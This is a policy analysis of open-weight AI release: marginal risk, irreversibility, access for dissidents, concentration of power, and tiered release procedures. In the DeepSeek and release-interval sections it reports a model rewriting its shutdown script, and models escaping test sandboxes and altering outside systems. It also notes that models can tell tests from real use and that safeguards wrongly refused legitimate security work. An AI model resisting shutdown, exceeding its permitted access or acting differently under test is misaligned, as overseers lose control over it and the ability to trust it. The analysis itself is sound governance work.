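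In most cases, the best argument for openness is that models at least as capable are already available. Most open models do not lead in any dangerous capability, and it would be hard to justify withholding the weights of an ordinary chatbot when people can already download several better ones.

However, the estimate of marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline, which should be the help a wrongdoer could actually get without the open model. A closed model may be able to write an exploit, but that does not help a wrongdoer if the model's safeguards block the request. An analyst who compares the open model with the closed model's full ability will then underestimate the marginal risk.

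The usual method also handles irreversibility poorly, because a model's marginal risk can grow after release even if its weights don't change. Suppose a developer publishes weights because a hosted model already gives the same dangerous help. If the host later blocks that help, the open weights become the easiest way to get it, and the developer can't withdraw them. A developer about to publish should therefore compare its model mainly with sources that nobody can withdraw, such as textbooks and other open models.

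Small increases in risk can also accumulate, as Bengio and colleagues warn. If each of twenty releases raises the risk by 3% over the previous level, each looks minor, but together they raise it by about 81% (1.03^20 ≈ 1.81). Developers could avoid overlooking this by comparing the risk after every release with the level on a fixed date. But the twentieth developer would then have to answer for risk that the other nineteen had mostly created.

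R Street goes further and argues that restricting a model only changes who can use the ability easily. Its evidence from Vidoc and Aisle offers some support, but the two firms searched code in which Mythos had already found flaws, which probably made the job easier than starting from scratch. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open models trail closed ones by several months in cyber ability, which also suggests that restriction still delays wider access to that ability.

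Anthropic argued in September that GLM-5.3 poses a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review report in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The added risk depends on how much more attackers can do with GLM-5.3 than they already could with Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and hosted models whose safeguards they can get round, so free availability alone does not show that the added risk is large.

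### Permanence as a benefit

An irreversible open release means that nobody can take the model away from its users. R Street says the June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed the world that the US government had a kill switch for the technology. A company in Nairobi that builds on downloaded weights can keep using the same version for as long as its hardware lasts, regardless of orders from Washington, changes to a provider's terms or retirement dates.

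Gladstein (2026) argues in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* that political dissidents need open-weight models. His example is an activist planning a protest at night. If she uses a hosted model, the provider can read her requests, the authorities can demand them, and a spy among the provider's employees could steal them. Hosted models also usually require a credit card, which excludes many people under authoritarian governments. She avoids all of these problems if she runs a model on her own laptop.

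Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, says it has helped dozens of leading activists use AI assistants over the past year. His examples of what they made include apps for the families of political prisoners. These examples come from an insider and do not measure how many people open models protect. But the argument does not depend on that number being large, because open models greatly benefit anyone who would have gone to prison over a leaked request.

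Contracts can offer some of this protection, since a provider can promise to keep data private and to give long notice before it retires a model. AI Frontiers calls such promises "parchment guarantees" and contrasts them with the technical assurance of a local model. The distinction is fair because a business can sue over a broken promise, but an activist may be arrested before a lawsuit could help.

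One limit to the argument is practical. Gladstein admits that truly local AI is still at an early stage and that models small enough for a phone can't run the agents activists need. Someone who has to rent machines to run a trillion-parameter model gains little from a licence to keep it forever.

Many users don't need the most capable model. An activist could write leaflets and organise volunteers with an older or smaller one, which Amodei would also be happy to see published. The case for irreversible release is therefore strong for open models in general, but weaker for releasing the most dangerous abilities immediately. The case for immediate release becomes stronger if the authorities use frontier models against people who have only old ones.

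The permanence of an open release also protects criminals from losing access to the model. A developer can't offer that protection only to activists, so anyone who values it has to accept that criminals will have it too.

### Inspection and repair by outsiders

The letter argues that a broad community can examine open models, find their vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) similarly argues that only people inside the company can examine the inner workings of a closed model. R Street compares open models to Linux, the open-source operating system, which it says runs more than 96% of the world's top million servers. Linux's openness has let many people find and fix faults.

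Outsiders have adapted open models extensively. AI Frontiers counted more than 38,000 derivatives of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Llama and 160,000 of Qwen by August 2025. But most of this work probably had nothing to do with safety. Bengio and colleagues say only that openness makes people more likely to find harmful flaws.

The comparison with Linux is weakest for misuse. A security flaw in Linux endangers the people running the old version, so they have a strong reason to install the fix. But if researchers find that a model helps with weapons, the people who most want the old version are those who would misuse it. A corrected model protects honest users from accidents, but it doesn't stop someone from deliberately keeping the original.

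In November, Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* quotes Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation replying that people can fix vulnerabilities they can see. Gilbert seems right about products built on a model, because their owners can update them. Princen's argument is stronger on deliberate misuse, but "by definition" overstates it, because a weak open model can be less dangerous than a powerful hosted one.

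Amodei doubts the letter's further claim that broad access to capable models helps defenders. He thinks attackers are at least as likely as defenders to gain more from it. Which side gains more probably varies by field. In computer security, a defender can use the same model as the attacker to find a flaw first, but in biology, knowing how a virus works does not by itself produce a vaccine.

#### What Hugging Face did in July

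The most discussed evidence for openness comes from an attack on Hugging Face. An AI agent system broke in through the company's data-processing pipeline, stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the investigators wanted to use AI models to analyse a record of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions.

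Hugging Face's team first tried hosted frontier models, which Fortune (2026) reports the company later named as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. To analyse the attack, the team had to submit real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked these requests. The team then ran Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

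David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, concluded that American developers should not limit their models on tasks that Chinese models will do. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, told Forlini that such models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission" (*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026). The company was more careful than either man in its own disclosure, writing that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

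One case is enough to show that hosted safeguards can obstruct legitimate defenders during an emergency and that an open model can be good enough to take over. It also shows a benefit that better filters on hosted models would not provide, which is that a company can run an open model itself if it does not want to send stolen credentials to another company.

The Hugging Face case can't show how often this happens, or whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall. Hugging Face also has expert staff and powerful hardware, which a small firm may lack. A provider could also have reduced the problem without an irreversible release by approving incident responders in advance for a less restricted hosted model. That would help only those who had applied before the attack.

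The refusals that made GLM-5.2 valuable to the defenders in this case are also a reason to think its marginal risk was above zero. If Opus and Fable refused to handle exploits for Hugging Face, they would presumably have refused at least some attackers who made similar requests, and GLM-5.2 would have been just as useful to those attackers.

### Concentration of control

If developers never publish their best models, a few companies will decide who may use them and for what. According to Newsroom America, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power. Brookings worries that dominant providers would influence regulators and get rules that keep competitors out. AI Frontiers describes an economy in which workers and public agencies must "rent their digital plows from a handful of companies".

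Dependence on a few proprietary providers can also be hard to reverse. Once hospitals and ministries have built their work around two or three providers, switching becomes expensive, and potential competitors may have gone out of business for lack of customers. A government could not then restore competition by changing one rule. Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) says that Canada's national AI strategy treats open-source AI as an alternative to dependence on a small number of proprietary systems.

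Some evidence suggests that open models restrain the large providers. Cybernews reports that the bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models. Customers who can switch have more bargaining power even if they stay. The evidence that concentration would otherwise become permanent is weaker, and consists mostly of comparisons with search engines, cloud services and social media.

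Open release may also fail to prevent concentration. AI Frontiers admits that frontier models require immense capital and that only firms with other sources of income may be willing to give them away, perhaps only for a time. Meta, for example, built its reputation on Llama, released Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, and returned to open weights with the smaller Muse Glimmer in August, according to NDTV. A published model stays available but becomes outdated, and users depend on a few developers for its successor. Control over the necessary chips can remain concentrated even if every model is open.

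Amodei agrees that open weights strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". Others have long had both concerns. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the technology-policy scholar David Evan Harris, who thinks it is important that no single entity acts as gatekeeper to AI, but also that unsecured AI poses an enormous risk nobody can yet contain. Regulators could reduce this conflict through competition law or publicly owned models, for example. These would probably take longer than publishing weights, but a government could change them later.

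### The burden of proof

Nobody can prove that a new model is safe or that it will cause a disaster, so much depends on who has to produce the evidence. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency that advises the president, found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. The advice was sensible for the models of the time, but it predates DeepSeek R1 and every model in the 2026 dispute.

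An August 2025 article in AI Frontiers argues that publication should remain the default. It would allow a restriction only when there is strong evidence of an unacceptable risk that measures with fewer downsides cannot reduce. The article said that even the best models offered wrongdoers only negligible advantages. That claim is now much weaker for computer security, because by October 2026 Epoch AI had found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits.

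Buytaert also starts from publication but sets out a more exact test. Before a government blocks a model, it should have clear evidence that the answer to both of these questions is yes:

- Would the release make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other available tools?
- Would blocking it meaningfully reduce the danger, without merely moving the model to another country or distributor?

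He reserves this test for mass-casualty or comparably systemic harm. For other harms, he prefers separate rules for whoever controls each step, much as governments regulate carmakers, drivers and bars separately. Developers would be responsible for testing, distributors for the origin and integrity of files, and product builders for what a model may do in their systems.

Amodei's second question is also disputed. He says that a ban on use by American businesses would not stop bad actors, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. Tech Policy Press replies that a ban could reach the platforms that distribute weights and the cloud companies that run them, and that governments still outlaw guns even though criminals may obtain them. The argument about platforms and cloud companies, like other arguments for putting pressure on hosts, is stronger for very large models than for ones that fit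 on a laptop.

Others put more of the burden on the developer. Amodei and Senator Mark Warner want mandatory tests for the most capable models, and *Beyond the Binary* calls for safety assurances before developers openly release powerful models. CSET quotes an earlier argument by the Centre for the Governance of AI that for some highly capable models, open-sourcing "may pose sufficiently extreme risks to outweigh the benefits".

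| Position | Before a capable model's release | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| NTIA in 2024 | The government monitors the risks | Publish |
| AI Frontiers | If necessary, outside evaluation and a documented decision | Publish |
| Buytaert | The developer tests the model | Publish |
| Amodei | Mandatory safety tests | His statement does not say |
| *Beyond the Binary* | Safety assurances for powerful models | Hold back until the developer can give them |

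The two positions are closer than they appear. AI Frontiers could accept compulsory outside evaluation, and Amodei would exempt less capable models entirely. They disagree most about what to do when an evaluation's result is unclear.

Who bears the burden of proof can decide whether a model is released, even when the evidence and the risk threshold are the same. Suppose a release would bring 50 units of benefit and a catastrophe would cause 1,000 units of harm. Judged by expected value, the release is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is below 5%. After testing, experts can say only that the chance is between 1% and 10%. If the government must prove that the chance is above 5% to block the release, it will fail and the developer will publish. If the developer must prove that the chance is below 5% before publishing, it will also fail and the model will stay closed.

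Irreversibility is a reason to put more of the burden on the developer when the possible harm is very large and a few months of testing could narrow the range of estimates. This reason is much weaker when further tests would teach little, because waiting for more evidence could then become a permanent ban. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government restriction is currently the greater danger because of its consequences for innovation and liberty. A time limit on any delay to release would address part of that concern.

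### Disagreements that evidence could settle

Several of these disputes are about facts, even though nobody has yet collected the necessary evidence:

- **Whether open models help defenders or attackers more.** Researchers could compare how quickly each side finds and uses the same software flaws. The answer for biology would need separate work.
- **How much a particular release adds.** Testers could give volunteers the new model, an older open model or ordinary search tools, and compare their results on safe substitute tasks.
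- **How often hosted safeguards block legitimate work.** Providers could publish the rate of wrongful refusals among approved security teams.
- **Whether blocking a release reduces misuse.** After a restriction, researchers could look for the model on mirrors and foreign hosts and see who still uses it.
- **Whether concentration lasts.** Economists could measure how many customers change providers, and at what cost, in markets with and without good open models.

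Better answers would reduce disagreement among some people. If vetted hosted access had served Hugging Face equally well, Hugging Face's experience would be a weaker reason to publish frontier weights. A developer would also have less reason to accept the drawbacks of restricting a model if it became widely available within a week anyway.

People who agreed about the risks could still disagree about release. Suppose everyone accepted that publishing a certain model carried a 1% chance of helping to start a pandemic, and that withholding it would leave thousands of activists without a private assistant for two years. One person might say that the dead cannot be brought back, whereas the activists can have the model later. Another might answer that an activist arrested during those two years cannot recover the time she loses either, and that her loss is much more likely. Both losses are irreversible,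 so the choice depends on how someone weighs a small chance of very many deaths against a near-certain loss of freedom for far fewer people.

People also disagree about who may impose a risk on whom. A developer makes a choice for people who would not have agreed to it, whether it publishes the weights and exposes potential victims to the risk of a pandemic or withholds them and leaves activists dependent on a company in California. More accurate tests would show what both groups stand to lose, but not whose consent matters more.

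## Release procedures designed around irreversibility

Developers have to decide whether to release each new model openly while the debate over open release continues. Several have added steps before publication so that they can learn more and still change their minds. Their procedures differ mainly in what the developer can still stop at each step.

### GPT-2 in 2019

The best-known early example is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It therefore published the smallest of four versions first and the larger ones over the next nine months, an approach it called staged release.

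| Date in 2019 | Largest version published | Versions OpenAI could still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | The three larger ones |
| May | 355 million | The two larger ones |
| 20 August | 774 million | The full model |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | None |

Between stages, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse online. It also considered how easily people could get coherent text from each version and how soon other groups might copy the work. Outside researchers studied the larger versions before the public got them. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of generated articles, and the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's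 output, but it considered the detector too unreliable to use alone.

When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Waiting nine months let OpenAI find out more about the model's risks than it knew in February 2019, though the caution can look excessive now because GPT-2 is so weak by later standards.

Staging by size has a serious weakness. If a dangerous ability appears only in the largest model, months of watching people use the smaller ones will not reveal it. Other researchers also limited what OpenAI could prevent by waiting. In August 2019, two computer scientists from Brown University published their own attempt at the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so people already had a rough substitute for about the last ten weeks before OpenAI released the original.

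### Hosting first and publishing later

Developers now more often offer a model through their own servers before publishing its weights. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). Mistral previewed Large 4 in early October and released the weights about three weeks later, on 29 October. Before uploading the weights, either company could have added a filter, blocked an account or switched the model off.

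In this interval, a developer can see what people ask for and which tricks get past the model's refusals. Customers also find ordinary faults, and if the developer corrects them before publication, fewer people keep a faulty copy. Outside testers can try the model too. The UK AI Security Institute found that Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment, and researchers said this showed a lack of cybersecurity controls, as Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November. A result like that can change a release decision only if it arrives before the upload.

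Developers learn much less from hosting a model about what people will do with its weights. Users of an ordinary API can't retrain the model to remove its refusals, and someone planning to do so has good reason to wait for the download, because the developer can monitor use of the API.

The intervals are also short. Suppose that serious misuse of a hosted model is discovered once every 60 days on average. The chance of discovering at least one case is then about 17% in eleven days, 30% in three weeks and 78% in three months. Eleven days without a discovered case would therefore be weak evidence that the weights are safe to publish.

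Moonshot had also announced when it would publish the weights, and it doesn't appear to have named any finding that would have stopped the release. Hosting a model before releasing its weights preserves option value only if the developer is prepared to cancel the release. Otherwise, the interval may still help with sales and bug fixes, but it does little for safety.

Ding and Anderson report that Z.AI carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before it published GLM-5.3 in August. Those warnings were useful even if Z.AI had already decided to publish, because any flaws the organisations fixed would stay fixed after the weights were released.

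Meta's experience with Muse Spark 1.1 shows why the order of release steps matters. Meta released the model through an API on 9 July 2026. On 5 August, it disclosed that an outside testing company's configuration mistake had let the model reach the internet during a cybersecurity test, and that the model had altered another company's internal systems. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) uses the case to argue that Meta should test a version it plans to publish just as rigorously. Because Muse Spark 1.1 was a hosted model, Meta could still restrict its tools or suspend it after the disclosure. If Meta had published the weights on 9 July, it could only have warned the people who had downloaded them.

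### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer can learn more about an open model by attacking it before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity, then measured the result. In the biology tests, the altered model could browse the web, as any downloaded copy could if its user connected a search tool.

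OpenAI compared the altered model with its own closed model o3 and with other open-weight models. The results were fairly reassuring:

- **Biology.** The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below the "High" danger level in its own safety framework. It might slightly raise what people could do with open models, but did not substantially advance the frontier.
- **Cybersecurity.** It again did worse than o3, which was below the "High" level here too.

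The results are less comforting on one biology test, which covers tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, the practical know-how that textbooks tend to leave out. According to Zhang, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3. DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

Zhang interprets the study as finding that the release could add new biological risk, whereas OpenAI emphasised that any increase would be small. The results fit both descriptions. If several downloadable models are already close to expert level on a test, one more adds little, but the level people can already reach is a reason to worry.

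#### What the test can miss

Zhang proposes that developers state in advance which attacker a test represents, specifying the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI's team was probably stronger on most of these than almost anyone who would misuse gpt-oss. The exception is time, because someone who downloaded the model in 2025 can keep working on it for years.

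Tse and colleagues want worst-case tests to cover ways of changing a model besides fine-tuning, such as merging it with another model or editing its parameters directly. They add that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could make a model look less capable than it is. They recommend repeating the relevant tests whenever the training data, training method, tools or form of release changes.

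Zhang also quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A developer facing the same uncertainty about an open-weight release would have to withhold the weights or accept the risk.

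Still, OpenAI's approach is the right kind of test, because it measures something close to what downloaders will have, and it came early enough that OpenAI could have stopped the release. *Beyond the Binary* notes that OpenAI had already delayed the model, citing safety, but that the process was voluntary and internal, with no outside oversight. OpenAI did ask outside experts to review its method, but it made the decision itself.

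### DeepSeek's separate approvals

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek, whose open-weight models are among the most widely used, published a 12-page summary of its systemic risk policy. The company still intends to publish weights. But under the new policy it must approve hosting and publication separately, so a model allowed on its website and API doesn't automatically qualify for download (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026).

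DeepSeek assesses each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. In each area, it compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) points out that a model can trail in overall rankings and still be worryingly good at one dangerous task. This method should catch such cases.

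| Tier | Ability in a risk area | What publication of the weights requires |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The applicable safety assessments |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, mitigations, tests without filters, consideration of a phased release, and committee approval |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a sufficient safety margin, with an internal record, and committee approval |

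A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* describes the L3 rule as a ban on releasing the weights unless DeepSeek can show the safety margin. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to publish, at least for the most capable models.

*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's policy requires every model intended for open release to be tested in all four areas without the filters that protect its hosted service. Shortly before the policy appeared, an outside evaluation by Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and 12% with them, so testing only the hosted version would have missed most of the problem.

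Removing the filters is still a milder test than OpenAI's because it leaves in place the refusals that DeepSeek trained into the weights. A downloader can remove those by fine-tuning. Unless DeepSeek also tries to remove them, its test will measure the model as ordinary users will run it and underestimate what a determined attacker could get from it.

#### Who decides

DeepSeek cannot publish an L2 or L3 model without approval from a committee of at least seven people. The members come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts. The people who test a model must be organisationally independent of those who manage its release. That separation is sensible, but both groups still work for a company that competes partly by publishing models.

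Outsiders will have limited ways to check DeepSeek's release decisions. The company plans to state in each model's documentation which risks it evaluated and why it released the model. It doesn't promise to release its full analysis of the safety margin, and its red lines rest on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers, according to ChinaTechNews. Two equally careful committees could therefore reach different decisions about the same model.

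The policy is still a considerable improvement. In December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the documentation for DeepSeek V3.2. The company may have run some anyway, since a source had told the South China Morning Post about internal evaluations a few months earlier (*DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’*), but outsiders could not tell what those evaluations covered.

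Separate approvals also make it easier to refuse to release weights. If the weights fail the review, DeepSeek may still be able to sell access through its API, delay publication while it makes changes, or publish a less capable version. The same arrangement could tempt it to withhold weights for commercial reasons and call the decision a safety measure. Exame notes that DeepSeek has not named any model that it intends to keep closed, so the policy has not yet been tested publicly.

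#### Whether risk can rise in small steps

Small increases in risk could still accumulate under DeepSeek's policy, because the policy compares each model with existing ones. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 for ability in some risk area, and the red line is 85. A developer releases a model that scores 63, a rival follows with 66, and each later release adds another three points. The eighth release reaches 84, and the ninth would cross the red line at 87.

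DeepSeek's policy partly guards against this. Each model in the sequence would be at least L2, so it would need a red-line analysis, and an accurate analysis would block the ninth release. The safeguard is weaker if experts move the red line because the first eight releases seemed harmless.

L1 is a bigger gap. Suppose another developer mistakenly publishes a model that scores 90, and DeepSeek's next model scores 88. DeepSeek's model is past the red line, but it falls into L1 because it is below the strongest open-weight model, so it doesn't need the red-line analysis. Releasing it could still do further damage unless the two models are otherwise alike. For example, if it runs on a laptop, it could bring the same ability to many people who can't run the first model.

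A model's tier can also fall while it is still on DeepSeek's servers, because a release is judged by its marginal risk. If the best closed model scores 75 in January, a DeepSeek model that scores 76 is L3. It becomes L2 when a closed rival scores 80, and L1 when somebody publishes an open-weight model that scores 77.

Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend justifies a different threshold. A firmer rule would require a red-line analysis for any model close to a red line, regardless of what rival models can do. DeepSeek could add this rule without changing the rest of its policy.

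### Weights and abilities withheld in 2026

Several developers held something back in 2026, but they were not always clear about why.

| Developer | What it did | Reason given | Reason others might infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without weights | None reported | API revenue, official pressure or safety |
| Tencent | Reduced cyber functions in Hy4 before release | Its chief AI scientist warned of models that could do real harm | China's draft export ban on attack tools |
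| Moonshot | Took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro | None reported | The same draft ban |
| Meta | Offered Muse Spark 1.1 only as a hosted model, with plans to publish the weights of 1.2 | None reported | Commercial strategy |

Ding and Anderson connect the Chinese decisions to export controls Beijing proposed in October, which would ban exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. The timing is consistent with this link, and a model without strong offensive skills could more easily avoid the ban. Officials had also been talking to developers for months. Cheung and Wang cite a July Reuters report that China's Ministry of Commerce had summoned Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limits on their most advanced models.

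But Alibaba's commercial motives predate all of this and could alone explain its latest decision. The company had already kept Qwen 3 Max closed and sold access through its API. In January, Chinese media reported a disagreement between Alibaba's technical staff, who wanted to publish weights in full, and managers, who cared more about API revenue.

Tencent has the clearest safety motive. Its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said at an event in Hong Kong that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do actual harm. He was speaking generally, so even this does not quite explain what Tencent did to Hy4. The concern is realistic, though. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries.

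Alibaba retains the most control, because it can still restrict, withdraw or later publish its whole model. Reducing a dangerous ability is a compromise that lets a developer publish a useful model and keep any stronger version for vetted customers. Whether this keeps the ability out of circulation depends on whether the developer left the knowledge out of the weights or only suppressed it.

Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive cyber material from training balances cost and effectiveness well, but that no method eliminates the risk. Ding and Anderson also write that the recent Chinese models got better at defence as their offensive abilities shrank. That would be impressive, since offence and defence share so much knowledge. The claim would be more convincing if an independent team had tried to restore the offensive skills by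 fine-tuning.

### Two proposals for tiered release

Developers have so far made release decisions by their own rules, which can lead to inconsistent results. *Beyond the Binary* gives an example from 2025, when Anthropic applied extra caution to Claude Opus 4 because of possible weapons risks, while DeepSeek openly published an R1 update that scored higher on combined capability benchmarks. The benchmarks did not measure the same risks, so the models may not have been equally dangerous, but there was no common standard for checking whether they were.

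*Beyond the Binary* (Centre for Future Generations, Brussels, July 2025) and the framework by Tse and colleagues (2026) both propose that a model's risk should determine how openly it is released. They differ most in who would set the standard.

Tse and colleagues leave the release decision to the developer, which places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if people strip out the safeguards, so the developer may publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer chooses a restricted or staged release. In the red zone, it suspends the release. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the only remaining measures are those that hosting platforms and others outside the company can take.

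The framework bases its risk rating on the setting in which people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after modification, and how well society could cope, but it has no formula for combining these factors. This makes the method flexible enough to use now, but a developer in a hurry could also rationalize a green rating.

*Beyond the Binary* proposes that government AI safety institutes develop risk thresholds and documented testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as biology. Openness would then depend on how much safety the developer had demonstrated. An outside standard is harder for a developer to adjust in its own favor, and it would let people compare decisions across companies. But it would take longer to agree on, and the report acknowledges that national institutes have very different priorities. The report also accepts that some future models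 may never qualify for open release, while Tse and colleagues treat that possibility more as a suspension pending re-evaluation.

Both proposals include intermediate forms of access. These differ in how much the developer can still stop:

| Form of access | What the developer can still stop | What it can no longer stop |
|---|---|---|
| Testing inside the company | The whole release | Theft or leaks that have already happened |
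| A sandbox, where researchers use the model without getting its weights | All further use | Use of results that researchers have already taken away |
| Hosting through an API | All further use | Use of answers already given |
| Download for approved researchers | New approvals | Use or leaks of copies already handed over |
| Open download | Its own supply of the files | Use and copying by anyone who has them |

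Letting approved researchers download a model's weights is much closer to open release than to hosting, as the leak of Meta's first LLaMA showed. Suppose a developer approves 200 people and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights within a year, through carelessness, theft or intent. If leaks are independent, the probability of at least one that year is about 63%.

*Beyond the Binary* bases its approved-download scheme on medical databases such as the UK Biobank, which vet users and require them to protect the data. Good security would make a leak less likely but couldn't reverse it. For a model whose weights would be dangerous if made public, a sandbox is the better choice, even though it rules out some research that needs the weights themselves.

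In China, the law professor Chen Bing has proposed a stricter scheme run by the state. Cheung and Wang report that he would require developers to register basic open models with the authorities, and would subject frontier open models to a security assessment and export controls. Technology central to national security would, in principle, stay closed. Unlike a company's policy, such a scheme could stop a developer that wanted to publish anyway, but it would also let officials block a safe model for political reasons.

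### Whether US government review covers open weights

The Trump administration has a voluntary programme for reviewing the safety of AI models before release, but in August 2026 MacCarthy wrote that it apparently excludes open-weight models. He described the programme as secretive and little understood, so its exact scope is uncertain. He attributed the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, which were resisting proposed restrictions on Chinese open models.

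If MacCarthy is right, the programme reviews releases that developers can still reverse and omits those they can't, which need review more. The government's testing centre, CAISI, assesses open models, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, but the developers didn't need its approval to publish either one.

Testing an open model is useful even though people can strip out its safeguards afterwards. Reviewers can test it without safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and base their advice on what it can do. This answers the objection that testing is pointless better than MacCarthy's reply that closed models can lose their safeguards too.

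The review would also need consequences. MacCarthy calls the current programme voluntary in name only, since companies that refuse to cooperate risk export controls or other intervention. He wants Congress to make reviews mandatory and ban models that fail. A mandatory review could stop an American developer from publishing its weights, but a Chinese developer could still upload its own from Beijing even if American reviewers objected.

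MacCarthy proposes making compliance with US safety rules a condition of access to the American market for all models, open or closed. That would give foreign developers who want American customers a reason to submit their models before publication.
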